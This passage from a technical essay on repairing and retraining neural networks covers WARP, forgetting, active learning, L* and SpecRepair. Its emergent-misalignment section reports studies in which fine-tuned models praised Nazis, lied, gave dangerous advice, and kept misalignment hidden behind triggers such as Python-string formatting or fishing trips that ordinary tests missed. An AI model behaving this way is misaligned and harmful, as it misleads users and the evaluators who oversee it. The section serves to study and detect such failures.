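1. Compute the gap and its Jacobian for every listed input at the current weights.
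2. Solve a quadratic program, which has linear constraints like a linear program but minimises a sum of squares. It looks for the smallest change whose predicted gaps are large enough. Inputs in the repair set may fall short for a penalty. Those in the preserved set may not.
3. Apply the change and test the real network. Stop if every input in the repair set has a gap of at least γₛ, and otherwise return to step 1.

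The guarantee for the repair set doesn't depend on the approximation, because step 3 measures the gaps on the real network. It holds for each listed text separately and doesn't cover other texts. There is no guarantee if WARP reaches its limit on the number of rounds without success.

The preserved set has a weaker guarantee. The quadratic program controls only the predicted gaps, and a large change in the weights can make those predictions wrong. Hsu and colleagues therefore check the preserved inputs on the real network at the end. The assurance comes from that check, which would also work after fine-tuning, while the constraints make the network more likely to pass it.

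WARP also certifies a safety radius for each repaired input:

    radius = gap / (2·L)

L is an upper bound on how strongly the last two layers can magnify a change. If the numbers that enter the repaired layer move by less than the radius, the predicted class stays the same. This guarantee covers infinitely many points and doesn't rely on the linear approximation, but it applies only to the text's internal representation. Replacing one word can move that representation by more than the radius, so the certificate doesn't show that the predicted class will stay the same when the wording changes.

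Sometimes the chosen layer's weights have so little influence on the gap that the constraints are hard to satisfy. In that case, WARP fine-tunes that layer and the classification layer on separate examples of the ordinary task before it starts the repair. Hsu and colleagues define the preserved answers as those the model gives after this fine-tuning. Answers that the fine-tuning changed don't count as side effects of the repair, although they would for a user of the original model.

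The evaluation of WARP covered two Transformers and two tasks, judging the sentiment of a sentence and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The repair sets contained texts that attackers had altered to mislead a classifier, for instance by replacing words. WARP corrected every text in the repair set and kept the answer for every text in the preserved set. It was up to 18.8 percentage points more accurate on unseen altered texts than the gradient-descent methods. Fine-tuning the full layer also corrected the whole repair set, but it did worst of all the compared methods on unseen attacks.

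## Training further on new examples

An engineer can also edit a network without a solver by fine-tuning it on examples of the desired behaviour. Each example specifies the output for only one input. The share-buying theory has 32 possible inputs, so six labelled examples leave 26 unlabelled, and there are 2²⁶ (about 67 million) ways to label those. The single property "never buy when the packaging is unsafe" specifies the output for 16 inputs.

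A list of examples can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs to a network that processes photographs or text. The existing weights and the training procedure determine the updated network's outputs for the rest.

### What one training step does elsewhere

Let f(x) be the network's output and w its weights. The new example says that the output at input a should be t. With the loss ½·(f(a) − t)², one step of gradient descent is:

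    w′ = w − η·(f(a) − t)·∇f(a)

The gradient ∇f(a) lists how fast the output at a changes with each weight, and η is the step size. At any other input b, a small change in the weights moves the output by roughly the gradient at b times that change:

    f′(b) − f(b) ≈ ∇f(b)·(w′ − w) = η·(t − f(a))·[∇f(a)·∇f(b)]

The term in square brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. We call this sum the overlap of a and b. If it is zero, b's output doesn't change. If it is positive, b's output moves in the same direction as a's, and if it is negative, in the opposite direction.

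The engineer chooses a, t and η, but the overlap depends on the weights produced by earlier training. The engineer can compute the overlap for a particular b, but does not choose it for every b. An engineer would not want to remove the overlap, because it also allows training on one foggy digit to carry over to others, and a model with no overlap between inputs would be a lookup table.

The three-unit network from the previous section illustrates this. It outputs −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the new example has a target of −0.2 at that input, and training may change only the weights on x in h₂ and h₃. One step with η = 0.1 lowers the weight in h₂ to 0.88 and raises the one in h₃ to 1.12.

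| Input | Overlap with 1.5 | Change predicted by the formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 0.95 | 1.43 | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| 1.5 (the example) | 4.5 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| 2 | 6 | +0.48 | +0.48 |

The output at x = 2 changes more than the output at the point the engineer was trying to correct. At 0.95 the formula predicts too small a change, because the step also turns h₃ on there. A real fine-tuning run repeats such steps many times, and the overlaps change as the weights change.

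### Forgetting, underspecification and negative flips

The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, taught a small network to add one to a number and then trained it only on adding two. It learned the new sums but quickly lost the old ones, an effect researchers now call catastrophic forgetting. Once the old examples have left the training data, their errors no longer contribute to the gradient, so training doesn't correct updates that change the network's outputs on them. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the resulting loss of accuracy "drawdown".

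Training on all the examples at once prevents that loss, but it still doesn't determine how the network behaves on inputs unlike the examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same image classifier many times and changed only the random seed, which affects the starting weights and the order of the examples, among other things. The resulting networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, so that test gave no reason to prefer one over another. Their accuracy varied much more on altered photographs, such as pixelated ones.

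Two networks of equal accuracy can make different mistakes on the same test set. If an old and a new model are each right on 90% of the examples, the new model can be wrong on some that the old one got right. These negative flips can make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of the test set.

### Emergent misalignment

In those cases the side effects are mistakes at the task the network was trained for. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found side effects unrelated to the task in language models. Their data set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaw.

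After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as intended. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not cause it. Training on the same insecure answers apparently did not cause it either when the user requested them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

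Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training on incorrect answers in many fields can cause broad misalignment, as training on insecure code does. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then tested each resulting model on 44 unrelated prompts. Every incorrect data set caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

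The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, which generated its own answers and was rewarded for wrong ones. The effect does not require a large model. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues reached a misalignment rate of 40% in a model with 14 billion parameters, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the questions and graders differ.

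### Which explanations have held up

Wang and colleagues explain the effect in terms of "personas". A network trained on much of the web can imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss because it makes bad car advice more likely, but it also makes other bad answers more likely.

To test this, they split GPT-4o's internal activations into 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. They then added these features to the original model's activations, or subtracted them from a misaligned model's, to see whether they affected behaviour. Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it caused misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér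 and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four models with public weights. Changing a single feature could raise misalignment in an aligned model to as much as 62%, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

On a competing account, the misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest near the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each prompt lay from its average activation on the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored the harmfulness of its answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before, so prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more harmful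 answers.

That figure makes individual answers look more predictable than they are, because Li and colleagues computed it on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the layer that gave the best result. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

The result fits the overlap formula. For the weights of a final linear layer, the gradient of an output is the list of activations entering that layer, so the overlap of two inputs is the product of their activations. Li and colleagues measured similarity in middle layers, which is related to this overlap but not identical to it.

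They present their findings as evidence against personas. When they merely instructed models to be evil, harm did not vary consistently with distance from the training data. Their findings rule out a uniform switch to an evil character, but they don't contradict the steering experiments, since a feature can cause bad answers and still be most active near the training data. Their other objection is stronger, but it applies to a different theory, that all misaligned models share one direction in activation space. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

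Training on insecure code doesn't find the narrow solution, which is to write insecure code and change nothing else. A possible reason is that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming narrowly misaligned, and is more stable. Soligo and colleagues found this, according to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). If so, the smaller edit has the wider side effects. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules to reach other solutions, but none gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

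### Repairs that pass the usual test

To reverse the effect, Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment on their test had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5%, although on a broader test some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully disappeared after 180 steps.

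Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether such repairs remove the misalignment or hide it. They asked the standard test questions but told the model to write its answer inside a Python string, a format that resembles the original training data. A model trained on 10,000 examples of good chat after the insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with this instruction, about ten times as often as without it, so the repair was slightly incomplete.

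Mixing good chat into the insecure code from the start did much worse:

| Share of insecure code in training | Test question | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 90% | as usual | at most 0.4% | at most 2.1% |
| 20% | with the Python instruction | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | with the Python instruction | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the usual questions would have concluded that a little good data had solved the problem. The trigger can also be arbitrary. Another of their data sets contained ordinary recipes, except that every fish recipe included a poison. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the fine-tuned GPT-4o answered "I feel bored on a road trip" without trouble, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

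"Inoculation prompting" adds an instruction to each bad training example that explains the bad behaviour, such as telling the model that it is malicious. The instruction is meant to account for the behaviour, so that training doesn't make the model malicious in general. This lowers the rate of misaligned answers in ordinary conversations, but Dubiński and colleagues could bring the misalignment back with harmless instructions, such as one to be direct and honest. These instructions had no such effect on the original model. They also retested the insecure code written for legitimate purposes. When the question mentioned preparing a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

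### What each remedy controls

Research on forgetting offers four standard remedies, each of which limits something different.

**Replay** mixes old examples into the new data, so each training step follows the gradients of both. This controls the error on the replayed inputs, but on other inputs only to the extent that they overlap with the replayed ones. When Kaczér and colleagues added randomly chosen examples of general chat to misaligned training data, the model learned its new task well, but the added examples gave mediocre protection against misalignment and more of the model's answers became incoherent.

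The best overall result came from adding only examples on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model, and from leaving out refusals. These examples form a replay set aimed at one side effect. To build it, the engineer has to know what that side effect looks like and have models that show it.

**Penalizing movement of important weights** does not require old data during the new training. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds a term to the loss:

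    L = L_new + (λ/2)·Σᵢ Fᵢ·(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old answers are to weight i, using the old data. In the three-unit network, suppose the only old example is at x = 0.5. h₃ is off there, so the weight in h₃ has zero importance. With a strong penalty on the other weight, training fits the new example at 1.5 by raising the weight in h₃ to about 1.53. The output at 0.5 doesn't change. At 0.9, where there was no old example, h₃ switches on and the output rises from −0.9 to −0.52.

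**Low-rank updates** (LoRA) restrict the change to a weight matrix W to the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The engineer trains only B and A, then uses W + B·A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that on code and mathematics, LoRA usually learned less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's other abilities.

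A small update can still affect many inputs. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the update changes the layer's output for an internal vector h by b·(a·h). The output therefore changes unless h is at right angles to a. Kaczér and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 updates in a few layers, in models as small as half a billion parameters.

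**Distillation from the old model** penalizes changes in outputs instead of weights. Kaczér and colleagues tested it in this form:

    L = L_new + λ·KL(new model, old model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the next word are. In tests by Kaczér and colleagues, the penalty prevented emergent misalignment. But they computed it on the new training examples, where the engineer wants the outputs to change. The penalty also prevented the narrow behaviour, and the model did badly on a synthetic arithmetic task that required answers unlike its old ones. An engineer could instead compute the penalty on other inputs, which would then serve as a soft preserved set. Kaczér and colleagues also point to evidence that the misalignment returns after a little further training without the penalty.

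### How small forgetting can be

Further training need not ruin a model. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) continued training models of up to 10 billion parameters on large new collections of text. They raised the learning rate again, lowered it gradually and replayed a modest share of the old text. On average, the results matched those of models trained from scratch on the old and new text together, with much less computation. This is strong evidence about average ability, but an average can still hide negative flips, and the method needs the old data.

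The source of the training answers also matters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared fine-tuning on supplied answers with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original ones. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the inoculation prompt from training at test time. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own answers, and about 22% after training on another model's.

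Keeping the updated model close to the old one doesn't help when the reward is bad, as the o3-mini experiments showed. A model can also forget little and still generalize poorly from the new examples, and most of the continual-learning evidence is about forgetting.

### Learning rules from successive batches

A system can also learn rules from data that arrives in batches. *Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming* (Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras, 2014) presents ILED, a system that learns when activities such as fights begin and end in surveillance video. It takes a stream of simple observations that people have already labelled, such as that one person is walking or that two people are close together. After each batch, ILED returns three lists: clauses it retained, clauses it refined by adding conditions, and new clauses.

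In their example, the first batch contains a fight and ILED learns a very general rule:

    fight-starts(X, Y) ← active(X)

It also stores the most specific description of each kind of case that the rule has covered. After two batches, this "support set" contains:

    K1: active(X) ∧ abrupt(Y) ∧ close(X, Y)
    K2: active(X) ∧ kicking(Y) ∧ close(X, Y)

In the third batch, X is active while Y walks at a distance, and there is no fight, so the rule is too broad. Adding the condition `abrupt(Y)` would correct the new case but lose the fight in K2. ILED may accept a refinement only if it still covers every description in the support set, and the shortest one that does is:

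    fight-starts(X, Y) ← active(X) ∧ close(X, Y)

ILED can refine a rule without looking at the old batches again, and the refinement is guaranteed not to cause forgetting. The refined rule covers fewer cases, so it cannot cause new false alarms, and the support set ensures that it keeps the correct detections. But a new clause might fire wrongly on old data, so when ILED adds one, it goes through the stored batches once and refines the clause wherever it fails. Katzouris and colleagues prove that one pass is always enough for the revised rules to fit all the old and new examples.

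ILED was compared with XHAIL, which learns from all the examples at once. Low precision here means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed activities.

| | ILED, batches of 50 | XHAIL, one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Real video: training time | 23 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Real video: precision / recall | 99.8% / 99.8% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| Synthetic data: training time | 34 seconds | 6 hours |
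| Synthetic data: precision / recall | 57.6% / 71.8% | 63.8% / 71.9% |

The near-perfect scores come from 1,000 time points that the researchers selected by hand to exclude labelling errors. On the harder synthetic data, learning in batches lowered precision by six points and made the rule set about 17% larger. ILED picks a new clause that suits the current batch, but that clause may need many refinements later because another would have suited the whole history better.

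### Is incremental learning to blame?

Learning in batches can't be the whole explanation for the lack of control, because ILED learns incrementally without forgetting, and D'Amour and colleagues' networks saw all their data together and still behaved unpredictably in other settings. Learning in batches does harm when the old data is no longer available. Losing that data would hurt ILED too, since it could no longer check a new clause against past batches.

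New examples don't fully determine how either a rule set or a neural network will behave on other cases. The rule learner PTR, for instance, changed eight recommendations that nobody had labelled. But someone could list those eight by comparing the original and revised theories, and could see which clause was responsible for each. After fine-tuning, the engineer has no such list and has to guess which questions to ask. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that the usual questions had missed because they thought to ask for a Python string. So the representation accounts for most of the difference, both in how far a change spreads and in whether anyone can see what it affected.

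ILED's guarantee limits its flexibility. It never deletes a clause or a condition, because that could require repeated searches through the history. It also assumes that all labels are correct and that old rules remain valid. If a new batch contradicts an old one, it stops and returns no solution. This would happen with any requirement that reverses an earlier answer, as many edits do. Gradient descent returns a network even when the batches contradict each other.

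## Letting the learner or a verifier choose the examples

In the previous section, an engineer chose the new examples or they arrived in batches. A training program can instead select which inputs to have labeled, and a verifier can supply inputs on which the current model violates a property.

### Asking for the most useful labels

In active learning, a program starts with a few labelled inputs and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It trains a model, picks the inputs whose labels should help most, asks a person to label them, and trains again. The simplest method picks the input about which the model is least certain. If pₖ(x) is the probability that the model gives to class k, one measure of uncertainty is the entropy:

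    H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ(x)·log₂ pₖ(x)

With two classes, an input to which the model assigns 50/50 probabilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with 90/10 probabilities has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the program selects the first for labeling. Some other methods train several models and pick the input on which their predictions differ most. Others estimate how far each possible label would move the weights and pick the input with the largest expected change.

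Suppose 1,000 inputs are in order, and those before an unknown border belong to one class and the rest to another. If the learner always asks for the label of the middle undecided input, each label halves the number left undecided, so it can find the border with ten labels. Ten labels at random positions would leave about 180 inputs undecided on average if the border is near the middle of the row.

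This works because we know that there is exactly one border. A neural network has no such restriction. Take the three-unit network from the section on solvers, which computes y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) for positive inputs, and suppose that we have labels only at 0, 1 and 2. A different network fits those three labels just as well:

    y = −2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

The two networks disagree most at x = 0.5, where the first outputs −0.5 and the second outputs 0. A program that looks for disagreement would therefore ask about 0.5, and a label of −0.5 would rule out the second network. But we could then add three hidden units to the first:

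    c·[ReLU(x − 0.6) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.7) + ReLU(x − 0.8)]

A network's output can have a spike of any height at 0.7 without changing at any of the four labelled points. A label at 0.7 would remove that spike, but a narrower one can always fit between the labelled points. Active learning can reduce the number of labels needed, but training still determines what the network does between those points.

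A program that chooses examples by uncertainty can also miss the worst errors. SqueezeNet was 99% confident that a fox squirrel was a sea lion, so the program would not have chosen that picture. *Deep Active Learning with Manifold-preserving Trajectory Sampling* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that estimating uncertainty from the labelled data alone is risky for deep networks.

### How reliable the savings are

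The natural baseline for a method that chooses which inputs to label is choosing them at random. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) repeated its experiments many times on nine data sets and found that, depending on the random seed, a well-established method could do significantly better or significantly worse than random selection on the same data.

The gains also depend on how many examples are already labeled. In *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025), which trained networks to estimate properties of blood flow, random selection gave the largest improvement with 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples, while the active methods were clearly better with 64 and 128. *Smart Cuts* (Lan et al., 2025) studied the detection of security flaws in software. Two standard methods had consistently beaten random selection on a data set with a balanced mix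 of safe and flawed code, but did not always do so on two unbalanced data sets.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) lists similar weak points: very few labels at the start, large batches, and new data that differs from the old. It also warns against comparing a method with a single random run, because the reported performance of random selection varies by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings.

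An engineer editing a model is likely to face several of these problems at once. The new requirement has few labels at first, and inputs that violate it are often rare.

### Learning an automaton exactly

For some symbolic models, a program that chooses its own questions can learn the target exactly. Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed this for deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton has a finite number of states and reads a word one letter at a time. The current state and the letter determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state.

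Her algorithm, L*, learns an unknown automaton by asking a "teacher" two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton should accept a particular word, much like requesting a label in active learning. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a word that the proposed automaton classifies wrongly.

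The lecture notes in University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a version with these steps:

1. Keep a list of access words, each of which leads to a different state, and a list of test words, which tell the states apart. Both lists start with only the empty word.
2. Extend each access word by one letter in every possible way. For each access word and each extended word, use membership queries to find out what happens when each test word follows it. If an extended word produces a pattern of answers that no access word has, it leads to a new state, so add it to the access words and repeat this step.
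3. Build an automaton with one state for each access word. A letter leads to the state with the matching pattern. Ask whether this automaton is correct, and stop if it is.
4. Otherwise, use a binary search to find the letter in the counterexample at which the automaton first goes wrong. This yields a new access word and a new test word. Return to step 2.

The notes apply this to words made of the letters a and b, where the target accepts a word if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. At first the only test word is the empty one. The empty word, a and b all get the answer "no", so the first automaton has one state and rejects everything. The teacher returns bbb, and L* adds the access word b and the test word bb. The second automaton has two states but still rejects everything, and the teacher returns bbb again. L* now adds the access word bb and the test word b, after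 which step 2 finds the fourth state:

| Access word | Accept as it is? | Accept if b follows? | Accept if bb follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no | no |
| b | no | no | yes |
| bb | no | yes | no |
| bbb | yes | no | no |

The word bbbb has the same pattern as the empty word, so a fourth b leads back to the start. The third automaton is correct.

Each counterexample adds at least one state, and the access words never outnumber the states of the smallest correct automaton. If that automaton has m states, L* therefore needs at most m equivalence queries. The number of membership queries is polynomial in m and the alphabet size, and logarithmic in the length of the longest counterexample.

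L* has this control because its hypothesis is a finite symbolic object and its teacher can check the whole of it. Membership queries alone could never identify the language, as lecture notes from the University of Warsaw point out, because infinitely many regular languages (the sets of words that finite automata can accept) fit any finite list of answers. Equivalence queries alone would be enough, given unlimited time, because the learner could try automata one by one until the teacher confirmed one.

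Such a teacher is hard to find in practice. Random tests can replace equivalence queries, but then the result is only probably close to correct. In special cases, a program can answer the equivalence queries. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) describes logical formulas for which one algorithm can be both learner and teacher.

### SpecRepair: retraining on a verifier's counterexamples

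A verifier can do part of the teacher's job for a neural network. It checks only whether the network satisfies the stated property, not how the network behaves otherwise. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) combines such checks with further training.

They first turn the property into a satisfaction function, f_sat, which is negative exactly where the network violates the property. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu gives each of five possible pieces of advice a score and chooses the one with the lowest. One safety property says that when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. If y₁ is that score, then:

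    f_sat = (highest of the other four scores) − y₁

SpecRepair then works as follows:

1. An optimiser searches the region for the input with the lowest value of f_sat. This is fast, but it can miss violations.
2. If the optimiser finds violations, SpecRepair continues training with a penalty for each counterexample xᵢ:

        L + Σᵢ μᵢ·max(0, −f_sat(xᵢ))

L is the original training loss, which limits forgetting. If the network still fails on a counterexample after training, SpecRepair doubles that counterexample's μᵢ and trains again. Then it returns to step 1.
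3. If the optimiser finds no counterexample, the verifier ERAN checks the network. SpecRepair stops if ERAN proves the property, and goes back to step 2 if ERAN finds another counterexample.

If SpecRepair has not repaired the network after a fixed number of rounds, it stops. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared it with nRepair, which sends inputs that cause violations to a modified copy of the network, and DL2, which adds the property to the training loss. They tested the methods on 36 ACAS Xu repair tasks and on 100 tasks in which a digit classifier's answer had to stay the same under small changes to a given image.

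| Method | ACAS Xu: repaired, of 36 | ACAS Xu: median agreement with old network | Digits: repaired, of 100 | Digits: median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 100 | 96.0% |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 84 | 97.3% |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10 | 91.9% |

The digit classifier was 97.8% accurate before the repairs. For ACAS Xu, the researchers had no access to the training data, so they used the old network's answers on random inputs for both training and measuring agreement. SpecRepair failed eight times on ACAS Xu. It ran out of time in six of those cases, and in the other two ERAN could not decide whether the property held. Goldberger and colleagues' solver-based method exceeded the three-hour limit every time.

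On a classifier for small colour photographs, SpecRepair succeeded in 88 of 100 tasks and DL2 in all 100. The median accuracy after SpecRepair's repairs was 69.6%, up from the network's original 58.6%, probably because the repair also included more ordinary training.

### Training a new network in every round

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, also add counterexamples to the training data, but they discard the network after each failed check and train a new one from random weights. Only the data carries over, so this is retraining rather than editing.

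They illustrate one round with this network:

    y = −ReLU(2x + 8) + 5·ReLU(−3x − 7) + 2

The property requires that y be at most 0 whenever x is at most 0. The verifier finds the counterexample x = −3, where y = 10. A solver then finds 0, the closest output that satisfies the property. The pair (−3, 0) joins the training data, along with randomly chosen nearby points that also satisfy the property. The old network violated the property at every x below about −2.41, so the next network may still fail somewhere else. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) also uses nearby points to help the network learn the correction for a whole neighbourhood.

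The main test used 11,050 scenes for which people had rated how appropriate it would be for a household robot to do various tasks. The first property required mopping the floor to be the least appropriate action when a child is within 0.6 metres. About 1.5% of the human ratings violated it. The second property compared pairs of scenes and required mopping close to a person to be no more appropriate than mopping close to an animal, whatever else was true of either scene.

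Zavatteri and colleagues tried five network shapes, with 54 to 100 hidden units, and three learning rates. All 15 runs for the first property ended with a proof, after 16 to 65 rounds. Test loss ranged from 0.059 to 0.066 for the initial networks and from 0.061 to 0.067 for the final ones.

The second property was also proved in all 15 runs, but some runs took much longer than others. Twelve took at most 11 rounds. The longest took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and it added 118,480 examples to an initial training set of 8,840. The network's loss rose from 0.060 to 0.161 in that run. All 15 networks provably satisfy the property, but some are much worse than others at the original task.

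Zavatteri and colleagues concede that the loop might run forever, but argue from learning theory that it ends with high probability. Their argument looks incomplete. Standard results of this kind assume that examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, but here a verifier picks them. These results also guarantee only a low error rate, and a single remaining violation keeps the loop going.

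### Does the loop have to end?

With rules, fixing a finite set of candidate edits in advance ensures that the loop between learner and verifier ends, even if there are infinitely many possible inputs. The verifier returns a counterexample only if the current candidate fails on it, and every later candidate has to handle all the counterexamples so far, so the loop never tries the same candidate twice. It ends either with a proof that a candidate meets the requirement or with no candidates left, which shows that none of them works.

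For example, suppose we want the share-buying theory never to recommend buying when the packaging is unsafe, and the permitted edits add one literal to the top clause. The five observable predicates give ten such literals, counting negations. The original theory violates the property on two inputs, which differ only in whether the market is established. If the verifier returns the one with an established market, five literals would block the purchase: `popular-product`, `¬unsafe-packaging`, `¬new-market`, `¬superior-flavor` and `¬established-market`. If we try `¬established-market`, the verifier returns the second input, which rules out that literal. Adding any of the other four makes the theory satisfy the property.

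A network's weights can take infinitely many values, so this argument doesn't apply to it. (Computers store weights with limited precision, but 13,350 weights of 32 bits each have 2⁴²⁷²⁰⁰ possible settings.) Boetius and colleagues analyse the loop for networks as a problem in robust optimisation, where a solution has to satisfy a constraint for every value of an uncertain quantity. Here the uncertain quantity is the input x:

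    minimise J(θ)   subject to   f_sat(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region

θ stands for the weights and J for whatever the engineer wants to keep small, such as the training loss. This amounts to infinitely many constraints, and each round of the loop enforces only those for the counterexamples found so far. If the solution to that easier problem turns out to satisfy all the constraints, it must also be the best solution to the full problem, since adding constraints can't make a better one possible.

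For a linear model with a linear property, the worst violation is always at a corner of the region. There are finitely many corners, so a verifier that returns the worst violation eventually runs out of new ones. The same reasoning works for a single ReLU or sigmoid unit if the region is a box. Because only the corners matter, Boetius and colleagues could skip the loop of verification and repair and solve the constraints for every corner in one step. With this method, 72% of a set of linear models for database lookup met the stricter of two specifications, compared with 58% for SpecRepair.

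In a full network, the worst violation can be anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change. If the region is unbounded, it can keep moving forever. In one of their examples, the requirement is:

    ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1   for every number x

The edit should keep ReLU(−θ) as small as possible. Suppose θ starts at 1. The verifier can return x = 1, where both terms are zero. Setting θ to 2 corrects that input and keeps ReLU(−θ) at zero, but then the verifier can return x = 2, and so on. The solution is θ = −1, which makes the second term equal to 1 for every x. The loop never reaches this solution, because for any finite list of counterexamples, some positive θ corrects them all and keeps ReLU(−θ) at zero.

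| Model | Region | Counterexample returned | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite set of candidate rules | any | any | yes |
| Linear model, linear property | bounded by flat sides | the worst | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid unit, linear property | box | the worst | yes |
| Linear model | bounded | any | no |
| Network | unbounded | the worst | no |
| Network | bounded | the worst | unknown |

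The last case still appears open. In 2024, *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* repeated that the loop has no general guarantee of ending. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), which uses a similar loop to produce stability certificates, also states limits on convergence. In practice such loops often succeed, and *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) says that the approach "surprisingly works" on many different problems.

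Requiring a small safety margin can make the loop finite. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) uses such a tolerance to bound the number of rounds in a related loop. A margin also works for the one-parameter model θ − x from the first section, where the property required a non-negative output for every x between 0 and 1 and the loop could go on forever. If each edit must make the output at least 0.01 on every listed counterexample, each new counterexample is more than 0.01 above the last, so there can be at most 100 of them. With this margin, θ may end above the best value of 1, but by no more than 0.01.

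The same reasoning applies to a network on a bounded region if the weights must stay within fixed limits and each round finds a suitable edit. The limits on the weights also limit how fast f_sat can change between neighbouring inputs. Each new counterexample must therefore be at least some minimum distance from all the earlier ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points. The maximum number of points can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, so this bound is of little practical use for a network that takes photographs as input.

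In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) obtain a guarantee by restricting the model instead. Their controllers divide the possible states of a vehicle or other system into finitely many cells and choose one action for each cell from a finite list. When a verifier predicts that the system could become unsafe, their method looks for an earlier decision to change, because a car, for example, may already be moving too fast to stop in time. The repair changes the action in some cells and leaves the others unchanged. Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure ends, although it may not find a repair.

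### What a finished loop proves

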